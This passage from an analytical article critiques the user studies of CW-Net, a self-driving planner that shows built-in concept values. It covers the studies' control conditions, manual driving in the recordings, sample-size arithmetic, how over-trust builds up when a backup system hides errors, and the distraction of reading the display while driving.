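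The nine experts should already have good mental models of the car, so if concepts help even them, the concepts probably add something that experience with the car doesn't provide. However, a comparison of only nine experts with 30 other people can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. If the study found that both groups benefited equally, it could easily have missed a real difference.

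Showing speed and steering is a much better control than showing a sentence about training, because both groups receive live information and an improvement can't come merely from having something extra to look at. But speed and steering describe what the car is already doing, much of which viewers can see in the recording. "Approaching stopped vehicle" describes a situation that usually leads to braking, so the concepts had an advantage as predictors regardless of whether they were faithful.

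A stricter control would have been the dashboard's map of the objects the perception system detected. If the concepts had helped people more than the map did, people would have gained something from knowing about the planner. Otherwise, a good picture of the surroundings might help just as much.

### Who was driving

Tomov describes the team collecting data with CW-Net on public roads. According to The Rundown AI, a person drove the car manually in the public-road recordings that the 99 people saw.

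This affects how the result can be interpreted, because when a person is steering, the planner may still choose trajectories, but they don't control the car.

Participants may have predicted what the car in the recording did next, in which case they were predicting a human driver. "Close to pedestrian" could help with that, because people also slow down near pedestrians, but it would help by describing the street. A program that labelled the video with no connection to any planner could have helped just as much.

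The other possibility is that participants predicted the path the planner would have taken from the same position. MIT News calls these "simulation studies" of how an autonomous vehicle will behave, which fits this reading better. The concepts would then explain the path that people had to predict. The test would still be easier than a real drive, because a human kept returning the car to sensible positions. If a planner drifts towards the kerb while driving on its own, it has to continue from that worse position a second later, and anyone predicting its path has to account for the drift.

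Manual driving was a reasonable precaution with an experimental planner that chose a path through a cyclist on the track. But the recordings can't show whether watching CW-Net drive on public roads helps people judge when to intervene.

### What people keep when the screen is off

The 99-person study tested situational awareness, which differs somewhat from the mental model in the paper's title. A display can help people predict what will happen in the next few seconds without teaching them anything lasting, just as a passenger with a navigation app can name the next turn without knowing the route.

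To test whether the mental model itself had improved, researchers would show people several drives with the explanations, then remove the display and have them predict what the car does in new scenes. The driving test of counterfactual explanations that Zablocki describes came closer to this, since participants made predictions about new scenes. The explanations that helped them were post hoc.

A different experiment suggests that much of the benefit for situational awareness may come from having any relevant explanation. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) used the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in which researchers interrupt a scene and ask people what is happening. Participants watched scenes of 30 to 45 seconds online, and each explanation supported one of three levels of awareness. All the explanations improved people's answers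 compared with the control condition, but there was no significant difference among the levels.

The short scenes may have hidden a difference between simple and elaborate explanations. Participants also had nothing else to do, so they could watch the road continuously, unlike a robotaxi passenger using a phone. Still, if simple explanations help about as much as elaborate ones in studies like this, a gain over no explanation is weak evidence that the explanation has to come from inside the planner.

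### The missing comparison

No CW-Net study gave one group built-in concepts and another a plausible but unfaithful explanation, although the fourth event came close to this comparison by accident. The studies therefore support the claim that people predict the car's behavior better with concepts than without them, but they don't show whether built-in concepts help more than post-hoc ones.

Few researchers in the wider field have examined this either. Researchers often score explanations by how accurately they reflect a model's reasoning and assume that a better score means better human understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody had tested this assumption experimentally at controlled levels of correctness. They ran a study with 200 people and varied how correct the explanations were.

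CW-Net would suit such an experiment well. The screen shows only eight or ten values, so a researcher could easily make a plausible false version, for instance by raising the value for "pedestrian" at a crossing where the planner is reacting to a stopped car. One group would see the true values, a second the false values, a third the output of the parallel version, and a fourth only speed and steering. The experiment should be run in a simulator, since nobody should test a misleading display on a driver in traffic.

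The choice of scenes would matter more than the number of people. Suppose the post-hoc explanation is right at nine stops out of ten and the built-in explanation is always right. Suppose also that people correctly predict what the car will do 80 percent of the time after a right explanation and 40 percent after a wrong one. The table shows how many independent predictions each group would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, using the standard formula.

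| Stops in the experiment | Correct with post-hoc explanations | Correct with built-in concepts | Predictions needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 76% | 80% | About 1,700 |
| Only those where the post-hoc explanation is wrong | 40% | 80% | About 20 |

A study of ordinary driving could therefore find no difference between the two designs even if one of them badly misled people at every tenth stop. To detect such a difference, researchers would first have to find the stops where the explanations disagree and establish why the car actually stopped at each one. They would also have to include stops where concept leakage makes the built-in explanation misleading, because choosing only the other design's failures would bias the result.

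### How over-trust builds up

A driver usually learns to trust a car by watching it behave well. That works badly when a backup system hides the planner's mistakes. Suppose a driver starts out 80 percent sure that the planner handles cyclists, which is odds of 4 to 1. The driver assumes that a planner that ignored cyclists would still happen to stop one time in five. Each safe stop then multiplies the odds by 5:

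$$4\times5\times5\times5=500$$

If the backup stops the car every time, the three stops are no evidence about the planner, because a planner that ignores cyclists produces the same stops as one that handles them well. The driver's confidence that the planner handles cyclists well should then have stayed at 80 percent (odds of 4 to 1), rather than rising to 99.8 percent.

Driving that looks right can't correct this error, so an explanation could help here, but it could also do harm. If a text generator had learned to write "slowing for the cyclist" whenever the car slows near one, its text would further reassure the driver, who would probably count it as independent evidence. In the track test, the low reading instead gave the driver reason for doubt, but a test with one driver can't show how many people would have noticed the number or interpreted it that way.

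People do adjust their trust when they can notice a system's errors. In *Examining driving behaviors and trust in an in-vehicle warning system under uncertainty*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) put 36 people in a driving simulator with a system that warned them of imminent crashes at a roundabout. Trust rose over time in the group whose warnings were slightly mistimed and fell in the group whose warnings were far off. The large errors also made people drive less safely, so the fall in trust did not fully protect them from a bad warning system.

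Drivers can notice a badly timed warning by comparing it with the traffic a moment later, but they can't easily notice a false reason for a correct stop. The car stopped, there was a cyclist, and the screen showed "cyclist", so nothing would have looked wrong even if the reason was false. Human-factors researchers use the term "silent failure" for driving automation that goes wrong without alerting anyone, and Wang (2026) studies how displays might support drivers' situational awareness in such cases. The planner's failure in the cyclist test was close to silent, and an unfaithful explanation would be too.

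The simulator study also suggests a way to measure trust without asking people. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict trust from a person's demographic details and the vehicle's movements, and it was right 86.42 percent of the time. The way people drive apparently gives some indication of how much they trust the system, and the CW-Net team relied on the same idea when it used the driver's chosen speed as a sign of caution. With more drivers and a control group without the display, speed would be a better test of well-placed trust than a questionnaire, provided that the planner could handle some of the cyclists. Trust is well placed only if drivers slow down for the cyclists the planner can't handle and not for the rest.

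### Reading percentages at the wheel

Online participants can study a screen for as long as they like, but a driver has to look away from the road to read it. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 28 metres during a two-second glance, more than the about 19 metres it would need to stop under hard braking at 5 metres per second squared. The driver may therefore have no room left to act on the explanation after reading it.

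According to The Rundown AI, the CW-Net team's project page described the method in September 2026 as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. The team also acknowledged that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that displays in production cars must avoid distracting people.

The need for time is understandable, because "Close to cyclist: 1 percent" could mean that no cyclist is near, that the planner has missed one, or that a cyclist is there but hardly affects the planner's choice. The driver has to look up and check the street to work out which.

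Plain words might be quicker to understand. Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025), in *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, compared textual with graphic explanations of a weather app and a sleep-tracking app in an online experiment with 293 people. Those who received text formed more accurate mental models. This result may not carry over to a car, because the participants weren't driving and reading a sentence takes a driver's eyes off the road. But a display could still use the planner's values to name the concept that most influenced its choice, and keep the full list for engineers. The drawback is that the driver could not have noticed that the number stayed low for the cyclist, because such a display would not have shown a concept with a low value.

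Speech leaves the eyes free but can become tiresome. *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles* describes an imagined family trip on which a car explains its manoeuvres aloud to a boy, until the voice gives the mother a headache and she switches the explanations to text on a screen. One fixed stream of explanations would not suit both of them, because the boy wants to learn, while the mother mainly needs to know whether she can rely on the car. To help her judge that, the car shows where it and the other vehicles will go next.

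*Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving on Driving Performance, Cognitive Load* (Kaufman, Costa and Kimani, 2024) tested explanations from an AI driving coach on 41 people in four groups and measured their driving, mental workload, confidence and trust. The groups were small, but the CW-Net studies lack this combination of measures. An explanation could improve a driver's predictions but worsen their driving by demanding too much attention, and only a study that measures both would detect this.

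A distracting screen is less of a problem for passengers. *What and When to Explain?*, an on-road evaluation, focuses on passengers who take no part in the driving. It argues that explanations reduce their anxiety by giving them a greater sense of control, and it recommends testing explanations with the people who will use them. Lower anxiety is a benefit for someone with no controls, but it is a poor measure of an explanation's quality because a false message could be just as calming.

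Some explanations can wait until after the ride. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and Jirotka (2025) argue that vehicles should explain high-stakes decisions partly to meet transparency rules, such as Article 12 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A passenger or an investigator could read such an explanation afterwards, when it would not be a distraction and there would be plenty of time to check it.

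The track tests suggest that delayed explanations may suit safety drivers too. The driver in the cyclist test noticed the low reading only gradually, so the display was more useful for learning between drives than for warning the driver during one. MIT News suggests that a driver with this knowledge could slow down or take over sooner in similar situations. That is plausible, but no CW-Net study has compared the number of takeovers or crashes with and without the display. The Rundown AI concludes that the team has not yet established whether the system reduces crashes.
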